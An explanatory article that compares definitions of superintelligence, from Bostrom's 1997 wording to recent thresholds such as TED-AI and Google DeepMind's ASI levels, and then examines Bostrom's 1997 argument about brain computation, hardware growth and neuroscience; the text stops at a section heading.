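# Superintelligence as an intellect better than the best humans in every field, and the case that it could arrive within decades

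## What superintelligence means: better than the best humans in practically every field

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far surpasses the human mind at nearly every kind of thinking, not just at one task such as chess or arithmetic. The best-known definition comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a short paper that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1997 and published in 1998. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counts social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity among those fields. He argues that the hardware and software for such an intellect could exist within the first third of the twenty-first century.

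Other writers have since defined superintelligence differently, some setting a lower bar and some a much higher one. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about machines and still predict different dates for its arrival. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, concluded that different definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement about dates for advanced AI, though not all of it.

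### A few basic terms

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through many simple units, loosely like nerve cells, along connections of different strengths. Those strengths determine what the network does with an input. Backpropagation is the standard way to set them. A training program compares the network's output with the desired one, traces the error back to each connection, and adjusts each strength slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many examples.

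A computer's speed in operations per second (ops) is the number of elementary calculations it carries out each second. FLOP/s is the same measure for calculations on decimal numbers. Moore's law is the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year. Bostrom preferred to state the law in computing power per dollar, because engineers may find ways to speed up computers other than shrinking the parts.

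Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that performs about as well as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. A typical human has little skill in chemistry or diplomacy, so an AI could meet this standard and still be far below the best humans in every field.

### Bostrom's definition, clause by clause

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to be "much smarter" than the best humans. A machine that only matched the best physicists, historians and negotiators, or beat them slightly, would not qualify. Bostrom does not specify how large the gap must be, and most fields have no unit for measuring it.

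"The best human brains" sets the comparison at the top of the human range. On the natural reading, a superintelligence must beat the best person in each field. This is a harder standard than it looks, because the best living mathematician is seldom also the best biologist or the best judge of character, so the machine must surpass a combination of abilities that no real person has had. A milder reading would compare it with the best all-round minds one at a time, but that fits poorly with "in practically every field". Either way, the comparison is with individual people. The definition leaves open whether those people may use libraries, calculators or other AI systems, a question that has become more relevant as such tools have improved.

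"Practically every field" allows for exceptions, so a superintelligence could presumably be mediocre at making perfume. But Bostrom names three fields that can't be exceptions: scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He doesn't say why he chose these three, but a plausible reason is that computers in 1997 had no real ability in any of them. Machines had long beaten people at arithmetic, and that same year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, so a definition that mentioned only calculation and games would have described something already partly achieved. Scientific creativity means finding new ideas, as opposed to working out the consequences of old ones. Social skills cover understanding people and dealing with them. General wisdom is the vaguest of the three, and Bostrom doesn't define it, but it probably means something close to good judgement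 about what matters and what to do about it.

The definition is about performance, and leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. Bostrom says a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue could in principle be superintelligent. Someone who thinks no machine could ever feel anything can still accept the definition and agree that a machine might meet it.

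The definition excludes a chess program that plays better than any human, because it does nothing else. Bostrom also excludes large companies and the scientific community, although they can do things that no single person can, such as design an airliner or sequence a genome. He excludes them because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

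### From Good's machine to the three forms

The idea predates the term "superintelligence". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) after giving talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This standard is in one way stricter than Bostrom's, since "all" allows no exceptions. Good included every intellectual activity because designing machines is one of them. An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Later writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that speeds up the research that produces better AI. However,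 Good's argument requires superiority only in designing machines, so a machine could set off the explosion without meeting his definition of ultraintelligence.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined the term more loosely, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition omits the three fields named earlier and the comparison with the best human minds, though Bostrom uses that comparison again when he discusses the forms a superintelligence might take.

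*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on the book, describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world would seem to it to move very slowly. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it can be improved by adding members or organizing them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. It need not be any faster than a person.

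The three forms are immediately good at different things. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, because the work does not divide well. Collectives do best on tasks that split into parts, and they can combine different knowledge and approaches that a single fast mind may lack. Bostrom calls what a system can do straight away its direct reach, and what it could do after first building other systems its indirect reach. The three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, since any one of them could in time develop the others.

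The 1997 paper did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, but a collective can now count as one. The difference is mostly how closely the parts work together. Human organizations are slow compared with their own members. In another example from the reading group, if someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, the company reacts no faster than the one employee on the spot, and whatever intelligence the organization contributes went into its procedures months before. A million programs that share what they learn within seconds would be much closer to a single intellect than a company is, though the book doesn't specify exactly when a group becomes one.

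### Rival thresholds

*Position*, a 2023 paper on levels of AGI by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Its performance levels are "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill), "Expert" (the 90th), "Exceptional" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than every human). Breadth is either narrow or general. The chess program Stockfish, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The paper uses the term "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that is both superhuman and general.

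This scheme differs from Bostrom's definition in two ways. "Superhuman" requires no margin, so a system slightly better than the best person at each task would qualify. The scheme also rates a system on *most* cognitive tasks, rather than in practically every field. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high, though probably below 100 percent, since individual people also have gaps in their abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They don't give a figure, and they leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

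Forecasters use a threshold called TED-AI, short for top-expert-dominating AI. Sarma and colleagues trace it to 2024 work by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. A TED-AI matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations. It is as broad as Bostrom's superintelligence but need not surpass the best humans. Given enough computers to run on, it could take over almost all remote work, yet it might be no better a scientist than the best one alive. TED-AI is therefore a useful marker just below superintelligence, but a forecast of its arrival does not give a date for superintelligence.

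*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security, stays closer to Bostrom by defining superintelligence as systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. The paper rejects AGI as a goalpost because AI abilities are uneven, so a system that can't fold clothes or drive a car might not count as AGI yet still be dangerous to a state. It treats superintelligence as the clearer notion. That is open to doubt, because it would also be unclear whether a system that couldn't fold clothes was better at "virtually all tasks", though the question would seem less urgent if the system were far ahead at everything else.

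*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report from Google DeepMind by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets by far the highest of these bars. It requires an ASI to outperform large groups of experts, rather than one person, on virtually all tasks. As an example, it imagines tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole specialized research field, spending ten years on a single problem. The ASI has to beat them reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because people can do more with better tools, which would keep raising the human standard. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI and have it solve the problem for them. Systems like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

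Genewein and colleagues chose this bar partly to avoid arguing about individuals versus groups. Millions of copies of a program acting in parallel can count as one ASI, so it seems fair to compare them with a large group of people. They considered another test, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans no longer improves its results, but rejected it because it might set a much higher bar and is easy to misunderstand. They also accept that a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, without surpassing them, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. It would fall between their AGI and their ASI, as would much of what Bostrom's definition covers. For example, a single mind somewhat better than Einstein at physics, and equally far ahead of the best people in other fields, might meet Bostrom's definition but do much worse than fifty thousand physicists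 working for a decade.

None of these proposals puts a number on "much". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to. The top level of its scale requires a system to beat teams of experts in every family of tasks by a standardized margin,

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average scores of the AI and of the experts in that family, $n$ is the number of tasks in it, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two from task to task. The AI passes if $m$ reaches a set value, for instance 2. This is a sensible test of whether the AI is really ahead. It is a poor test of whether it is *far* ahead, because the margin grows with the number of tasks. Suppose $s$ is 10 points. With 25 tasks the AI needs a lead of 4 points to reach 2; with 400 tasks a lead of 1 point is enough. A program with a trivial advantage would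 pass, provided the test was long. The scale has further requirements, among them that the system keeps improving itself, but none of them turns statistical confidence into size.

### Intelligence as a single number

All the thresholds so far compare a machine with people. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, human or not, and began from an informal definition: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned it into a formula:

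$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent, $\pi$, may be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. Formally, it is a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, receives the agent's actions and returns observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$, the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence, usually called its Legg-Hutter score.

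A game adapted from one in the paper shows how a single term works. Someone tosses two fair coins, and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total cannot exceed 1. One head comes up half the time, and two heads a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses "1" has an expected total of 1/2, one that always guesses "2" gets 1/4, and one that guesses at random gets 1/3. If the shortest description of the game took 20 bits, the formula would multiply each of these values by $2^{-20}$, about a millionth, and add the result to the agent's terms from every other environment.

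Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, so under this weighting an agent that expects simple patterns does well where weight is greatest. Excelling at one narrow task adds almost nothing to an agent's score. Deep Blue has a very high $V$ in chess, but chess takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

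Nobody can calculate this score. No procedure finds the shortest program for every environment, so $K$ is not computable. Neither is AIXI, the mathematical construction that would achieve the highest possible score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which set out to make the idea usable, describes the original as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Genewein and colleagues also treat it as theoretical. They use it to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, with AIXI at the far end and AGI and ASI as two regions along the way, and they see no need to fix the exact boundaries of those regions. The best human's score is also unknown, and we would need it to say that a machine had passed it.

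### One imagined system under each definition

Suppose a company trains a single system and runs a million copies of it. Each copy is far better than any living scientist at physics, biology, mathematics and engineering, and clearly better than the best humans at every other mental task except judging people. It is as good as the average adult at telling who is lying, whom to hire, and what the other side in a negotiation will accept.

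| Definition | Standard of comparison | Lead required | Breadth required | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI (AGI) | typical human | none | most cognitive tasks | Yes |
| TED-AI | best human experts | none | virtually all cognitive tasks | No, unless judging people is a permitted exception |
| Superhuman and general (level 5 of the 2023 scheme) | every human | any | most tasks, share left open | Depends on the share |
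| Superintelligence, 1997 wording | best human brains | large | practically every field, with three named | No |
| Superintelligence, 2014 wording | humans | large | virtually all domains of interest | No, unless judging people is a permitted exception |
| Ultraintelligent machine, 1965 | any human, however clever | large | all intellectual activities | No |
| ASI as Google DeepMind's 2026 report has it | tens of thousands of coordinated experts | reliable, and about ten times faster | virtually all tasks | In science perhaps; overall no |

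Of the definitions that allow exceptions, Bostrom's 1997 wording most clearly excludes a system that falls short of the best humans at judging people, because it lists social skills by name. Even where the wording is "virtually all", it is hard to dismiss this gap as one among thousands of strengths, because judging people is part of teaching, medicine, management, selling and politics. The gap would therefore show up in many fields at once, and the assumption that the system leads in all the rest would probably be wrong.

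If the million copies voted on whether a witness is lying, the result would be about as good as one copy's guess, because copies of one program tend to make the same error. With a million different people, many of the errors would cancel out. The copies help more in science, as long as the work can be divided. Fifty thousand experts working for ten years put in 500,000 years of labor. A million copies at human speed put in twice that in a single year, and each is a better scientist than any of the experts. So the system could well win the contest that Genewein and colleagues describe if the problem were finding a cure for a disease, and lose it if the problem were negotiating a peace treaty.

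The scheme of Morris and colleagues does not specify the share of tasks at which a system must be superhuman to count as an artificial superintelligence. Suppose a system is superhuman at 92 of 100 tasks, all but the eight that depend mainly on judging people. It would qualify if the threshold were 90 percent, but not if it were 95.

The Legg-Hutter score has no threshold, so it can't settle whether a system with poor social skills is superintelligent. It would also barely reflect that weakness. An environment that contains realistic human beings presumably takes a very long program to describe, so it gets a tiny weight in the sum, and doing poorly there would hardly lower the system's score. A single number could therefore hide a gap that is clear under Bostrom's definition, which names social skills as one of the fields.

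Even if the system failed the definitions, it could still be dangerous and important. It excels at engineering, which includes designing machines, so it could still start the intelligence explosion that Good described. In the terms of Bostrom's book, social skill might be outside the system's direct reach but within its indirect reach, because the system could do the research that leads to a successor with better judgement of people. Calling it superintelligent already for that reason would credit it with the abilities of a system it might one day build.

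### The objection that intelligence is no single scale

Some critics hold that all these thresholds rest on a mistake. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because there is no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could rank above them. If there were, zoologists could rank animals such as an octopus, a squirrel, a gorilla and a parrot by intelligence, and they cannot. Squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns for years, which no human could do, but are unintelligent in other ways. In his view, every mind is a different mix of many kinds of thinking, and future AI will be alien rather than superior.

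François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, reached a related conclusion the same year in the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet argued that intelligence is always intelligence at some problem in some environment, so humans are specialized in being human, just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses. To support this, Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

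The theorem is true, and it is easiest to see with coins. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then a thousand heads in a row are followed by tails exactly as often as by heads, the past holds no information about the future, and no predictor can do better than any other. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that the real world is nothing like this. It has patterns, and some predictors pick up more of them than others. A program with a built-in belief that heads come up 73 percent of the time does well with one kind of coin. Laplace's rule, which after $M$ heads and $N$ tails puts the probability of another head at

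$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2},$$

does nearly as well with that coin once it has watched for a while, and it also copes with coins of any other bias. After 150 heads and 75 tails, for instance, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. But it is blind to order. Faced with head, tail, tail, head, tail, tail, it settles on a one-in-three chance of heads each time, where a human soon sees the pattern and predicts every toss.

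Each of these predictors handles a wider variety of worlds than the one before, and none does much worse for it in a world of pure chance. One method can therefore be more general than another without working on every conceivable problem. MIRI makes the same point about Chollet's octopus, arguing that human intelligence, however specialized, was general enough to take people to the Moon, an environment for which nothing in their evolution had prepared them. The Legg-Hutter score also assumes a world with simple regularities, since it gives more weight to environments that have them. Rejecting that assumption means rejecting the score, and makes it hard to explain why science works.

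Kelly could accept all this and still deny that the many kinds of thinking add up to one quantity, but nobody has to add them up to call a machine smarter than people. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a center fielder in baseball, who needs the separate skills of running, throwing, judging a pitch and hitting. Every center fielder in the major leagues is plainly a better one than the post's author, because they are far better at each skill. In the same way, a machine that surpassed the best humans in every kind of thinking would be smarter than they are, however those kinds relate. Bostrom's definition compares the machine with the best humans one field at a time, so it doesn't require weighing physics against diplomacy.

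A common scale would be necessary only for mixed cases, where each side is ahead in something. Kelly has a point about those cases, and the system imagined above is one of them. Nobody can say whether it is smarter *overall* than a great diplomat without first deciding how to weigh the fields. Under Bostrom's definition, it is not a superintelligence. If machine intelligence stays a bundle of separate abilities, machines will overtake people gradually, one ability after another, as Princeton CITP also concludes. Superintelligence would then arrive only when machines surpass the best humans in the last of the required fields, and results in the fields where they improve fastest may be little help in predicting when that happens.

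Kelly also makes a prediction that does not depend on the word "smarter". He argues that because every design involves trade-offs, a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. Machines taken together outdo human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine outdoes an average person at everything physical. The trade-off may well be real, but a superintelligence only has to outperform humans. A general AI could be worse at chess than the best chess program and worse at predicting protein structures than AlphaFold and still be better than any human at both. Bostrom also allows a superintelligence to be a set of networked computers, which could include specialist programs. Attaching a crane to a racing car would make both worse, but a program can pass a chess position to a chess program and lose almost nothing. It is an open empirical question whether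 abilities for which no program yet exists, such as judgement in unfamiliar situations, can be combined in this way.

The definition survives the objection, but comparing field by field requires a list of fields. A reader of the Princeton post raised this problem in a comment, saying that everyone knows which skills make up center fielding but that it is far from clear anyone knows which make up intelligence. The choice of list can also decide whether a system qualifies. A system might beat the best humans throughout science but not at dealing with people. If the list splits science into a thousand specialties and counts dealing with people as one field, the system leads in all but one, which is surely "practically every" field. But if the list keeps science whole and counts hiring, teaching, bargaining, consoling, persuading and leading separately, the same system falls far short.

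Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal that scores an AI against a well-educated adult in ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. The domains come from psychology's most thoroughly tested theory of human cognitive abilities, so they were not chosen to favor machines. The method suits a definition of human-level AI, but it is less useful for defining superintelligence because its scale stops at about the point where a comparison with the best humans would begin, and it does not include wisdom as a domain.

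Wisdom is the hardest of Bostrom's fields to score. A chess game has a winner and a proof can be checked, but there is no comparable test for advice about whether to go to war or change careers. Wise people could grade the answers, but only up to their own level, because a judgement better than theirs may look to them like a mistake. MIRI gives a suggestive parallel. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not tell that it would cool a house, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. They could find out by switching it on, but advice on a war or a career is harder to test. The result may take decades to come in, and nobody can run the same life or the same century again with the opposite decision. Two careful judges who agree about every consequence may still disagree about which outcome was better.

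## The case made in 1997 for superintelligence within a few decades

Bostrom defined superintelligence in order to estimate when it might arrive. He began with the human brain, the only thing known to have human-level intelligence. He asked how much computing it does, when computers would do as much, and how soon neuroscience would know enough for programmers to copy its methods. Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

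1. A computer needs between $10^{14}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second (ops) to match the human brain.
2. The fastest supercomputers will reach that range between 2004 and 2024, and leading AI researchers will have comparable machines within another ten years.
3. By about 2012, neuroscience will know enough about how the brain learns, and about the structure it starts with, for programmers to use the same principles.
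4. AI made little progress in the 1970s and 1980s because computers were far too slow, so its record in those years is a poor guide to what it can do on fast ones.
5. People will want human-level AI, and what lies beyond it, strongly enough to build them.
6. Once human-level AI exists, superintelligence will soon follow.

If all six hold, superintelligence could exist by about 2033, when the first third of the century ends.

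### How much computing a brain does

Bostrom gets the higher figure by counting signals. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, or nerve cells. Each has about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second. Bostrom assumes that a signal contains 5 bits of information and counts each bit as one operation:

$$10^{11} \times 5{,}000 \times 100 \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17} \text{ ops},$$

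which he rounds to $10^{17}$. He thinks the true value can't be much higher and may be much lower, because the brain seems to do a lot of redundant work. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the background noise.

The lower figure comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. The nerve that leads out of it has about a million fibers, each of which reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

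$$10^{6} \times 100 \times 10 = 10^{9} \text{ instructions per second}.$$

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which brings the total to $10^{14}$.

This method measures useful work, so it leaves out any activity in the retina that adds nothing to the result. Its weak point is the step from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he first scaled up by the number of neurons and got $10^{13}$, then switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. His 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, and scaling by those numbers would give only $10^{12}$. Data from the retina can't show whether a larger neuron does proportionally more computing. The method also extrapolates from edge detection to abstract thought. Bostrom replies that evolution and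 learning have probably made a simple task like edge detection more efficient than higher thinking, so the cortex should be more redundant than the retina, and Moravec's figure should if anything be too high.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one. An ordinary computer would therefore have to run about $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions per second to match Deep Blue at chess, which is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Kasparov played about as well as Deep Blue, so the estimate fits if he could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support, because nobody has measured that fraction. If matching Kasparov had taken a machine ten times as fast, the fraction would have been a third, which might have seemed just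 as plausible.

The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand because they assume different kinds of program. At $10^{17}$ ops, a computer can perform a million operations per second for each neuron. At $10^{14}$ ops, it can perform only a thousand, so its programs must imitate groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one. Bostrom expected such shortcuts to be possible, but he thought programmers might be able to find them only by studying a working simulation of a whole brain. In that case, the first human-level AI would need $10^{17}$ ops. He also set aside the proposal by Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose that thinking depends on quantum effects in the brain, which he considered implausible.

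### When computers would be fast enough

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ ops. If computing speed doubles every $T$ years, the time needed to reach a speed $C$ is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{C}{1.5 \times 10^{12}}.$$

Bostrom used two doubling times: 18 months, the usual statement of Moore's law at the time, and 12 months, which the latest data suggested. The formula gives these dates:

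| Speed needed (ops) | Doublings | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 |
| $10^{17}$ | 16.0 | start of 2014 | start of 2022 |
| $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | start of 2024 |

Bostrom gives 2004 to 2008 for the lower bound, but 2008 is a year later than the formula gives. He gives 2015 and 2024 for the upper bound. These upper-bound dates fit $2.5 \times 10^{17}$, so he probably used that unrounded figure, although he writes $10^{17}$ in the text.

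Because the growth is exponential, even large errors in the brain estimate change the dates only a little. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Bostrom thought, computers need 3.3 more doublings, which take three to five years. The forecast depends much more on whether the doubling continues, and Bostrom trusted Moore's law for only about fifteen years, until 2012. By then, a supercomputer would reach about $5 \times 10^{16}$ ops at the faster rate and $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ at the slower one. Both are well above Moravec's figure but below the upper bound.

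For the years after 2012, Bostrom relied on a looser argument. Computing power had kept growing as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and they had several ideas for increasing it further, such as stacking circuits in layers, using new materials and linking many processors together. He accepted that studies of what is physically possible can't show when engineers will achieve it. He also pointed out that the industry was spending $20 to $30 billion a year on chip research, and that progress could slow when this spending stopped growing.

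The dates are for the best supercomputers, which AI researchers could not normally use. One machine of $3 \times 10^{12}$ ops, which the US government had ordered for work on nuclear weapons, cost $94 million. Bostrom therefore allowed up to ten more years for AI laboratories to get the same computing power. On his slowest assumptions, this means 2034, just after the period he was arguing for.

Bostrom (2000) later repeated the calculation with a slower doubling time in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. He started from Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM planned to finish around 2005 with a speed of $10^{15}$ ops. If speed doubled every two years, the best machines would reach $10^{17}$ before 2019. But he also allowed more time for human-level AI to arrive, arguing only that it might well appear within fifty years.

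### Software that learns as a brain does

Bostrom did not expect people to write an intelligent program by hand. The best-known attempt was CYC, a huge store of facts and rules of thumb that a team had been typing in for more than a decade. He thought it might be useful for some practical tasks but would hardly convince a skeptic that superintelligence was near. Bostrom (1997), an earlier version of the same paper, adds that if hand-coding were the only way forward, it would not be absurd to believe that human-level AI will never happen. He therefore looked for ways a machine could learn mostly by itself, as a child does.

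Bostrom doubted that backpropagation would lead to human-level AI. The method worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but training time tended to rise dramatically as networks grew. It also required the error of every output neuron, and he did not see where such detailed feedback could come from outside a few specialized tasks. Neuroscientists also considered it an unrealistic account of how brains learn.

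He preferred Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active at the same time. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, x_i x_j,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activities of the two neurons, $\Delta w_{ij}$ is the change in the strength of the connection between them, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Nobody has to supply the right answer. If a network often receives the sight of a lemon together with its smell, the connections between the neurons for each grow stronger, and eventually the sight alone will activate the neurons for the smell.

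The earlier version of the paper calls this rule "perfectly scaleable", because each update involves only two neurons, however large the network is. The revised paper says only that it might scale better than backpropagation. The weaker claim is safer, because the computation needed for one round of backpropagation also grows only in proportion to the number of connections. The number of rounds a network needs before it can do anything useful matters more, and that cannot be inferred from the simplicity of the rule.

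Bostrom conceded that no one had explained how Hebbian learning alone could produce everything a brain learns, such as structured long-term memories. He expected the brain to need at least a second rule for learning from rewards, and perhaps others not yet discovered. Still, he thought neuroscience was close to identifying the brain's learning rules, and that there might be as few as two or three, though he had no direct count to support that number.

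A machine with the right learning rules would also need experience to learn from and a suitable initial structure. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already provide the experience. Bostrom pointed out that people born blind or deaf still develop normal intelligence, so no single sense is essential. The initial structure was more of a problem, because if each human ability depends on its own complicated inborn circuit, neuroscientists would have to work out the circuits one by one, and human-level AI could take far longer.

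### How much of the brain's design is inborn

Bostrom argued that the inborn part is probably small. His main evidence concerned the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which does most of the high-level processing that sets humans apart from other animals. He thought the neocortex starts out as a fairly general-purpose learner and that its regions specialize mostly through experience.

An experiment on newborn ferrets seemed to show this. In 1988 Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerve fibers from the eyes into a pathway that normally carries sound signals to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to visual features, such as lines at a particular angle. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, describe a later test in which such ferrets could detect light through the rewired pathway. They largely lost this ability when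 the experimenters destroyed the auditory cortex.

Bostrom's human example was a 1997 study of people who had been blind from an early age. They made more errors reading Braille by touch when researchers disrupted their visual cortex with magnetic pulses, which suggested that they were using it to read. He also noted that when a child suffers brain damage early enough, other parts of the cortex can often take over the lost functions. He mentioned exceptions elsewhere in the brain, such as the hippocampus. People who lose it can no longer learn new facts or remember new events.

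Two further arguments came from anatomy and evolution. The neocortex has much the same layers, cell types and circuits in all its regions, and even in different species, which suggests that it does similar things everywhere. Humans also pulled ahead of other animals in a fairly short period of evolution, too short for natural selection to have built much specific knowledge into the extra cortex. Moravec adds that the genome contains a few billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. With tens of thousands of connections for every bit, genes cannot specify each one individually. However, a few billion bits is still several hundred megabytes, so the design could be far smaller than the finished brain and still take a long time to work out.

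Makin and Krakauer reject the usual reading of the rewiring evidence, arguing that the cortex cannot take on a fundamentally new function even early in life. The rewired ferrets only had to detect a light, and the auditory cortex may already be able to detect signals of any kind. In blind people, touch may reach the visual cortex through connections that everyone has and that merely become stronger. Recovery from early damage is also less impressive than Bostrom suggested. Most children who have a stroke around birth have lifelong impairments. Some develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, but they rely on matching areas on the right that also take part in language in healthy people. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* reports that tests showed the rewired ferrets' vision was degraded.

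Part of this criticism supports Bostrom's argument. If the auditory cortex can process sight because all the primary sensory areas perform similar operations, scientists need to discover only one basic method for those areas instead of several. But the claim that an inborn blueprint limits what each region can ever do weakens his argument. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows whether the ferret experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently from the sensory areas. The prefrontal cortex is important for planning and reasoning, so we may learn little from the similarity among the sensory areas about the abilities that matter most here.

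More recent evidence leaves the issue open. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, review studies in which the visual cortex of people born blind responded to spoken language and arithmetic, and responded more strongly to harder problems or more complex sentences. In one study, people with stronger responses also did better on grammar tests. Xiao and colleagues doubt that stronger versions of existing connections can explain all this, but don't claim anyone has conclusively shown a new kind of computation. They also report that the visual cortex of blind people keeps much of its usual map-like layout. The cortex therefore seems flexible within a partly inborn framework, and it is still unclear how much neuroscientists would need to know about that framework to copy it.

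Bostrom himself raised the objection that some whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than humans, yet do not seem to have abstract language or human-level understanding. He describes an experiment in which one dolphin learned to operate a device that released fish on both sides of a net. The experimenters then moved this dolphin to the other side and put a second dolphin next to the device. The second dolphin took as long to work it out as the first had, so the first had apparently not told it what to do, even though both would have been fed.

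He answered that the crucial difference could be simple. Perhaps humans have an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, which would be of little use to a dolphin. More likely, he thought, the human cortex has some structural features that other animals lack, but these result from changes to just a few basic settings. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that human intelligence must need a lot of inborn wiring. But it also means that a large cortex with the usual learning rules is not enough, and that programmers would have to find what is missing, which could be very hard even if the difference is small.

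Bostrom estimated that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012, and called this "a wild guess". His reasons were that computational neuroscience had barely existed fifteen years earlier, and that better scanners, electrodes and drugs were on the way. These are good reasons to expect fast progress, but they don't show how much remained to be discovered.

### Why AI had stalled, and why people would keep building it

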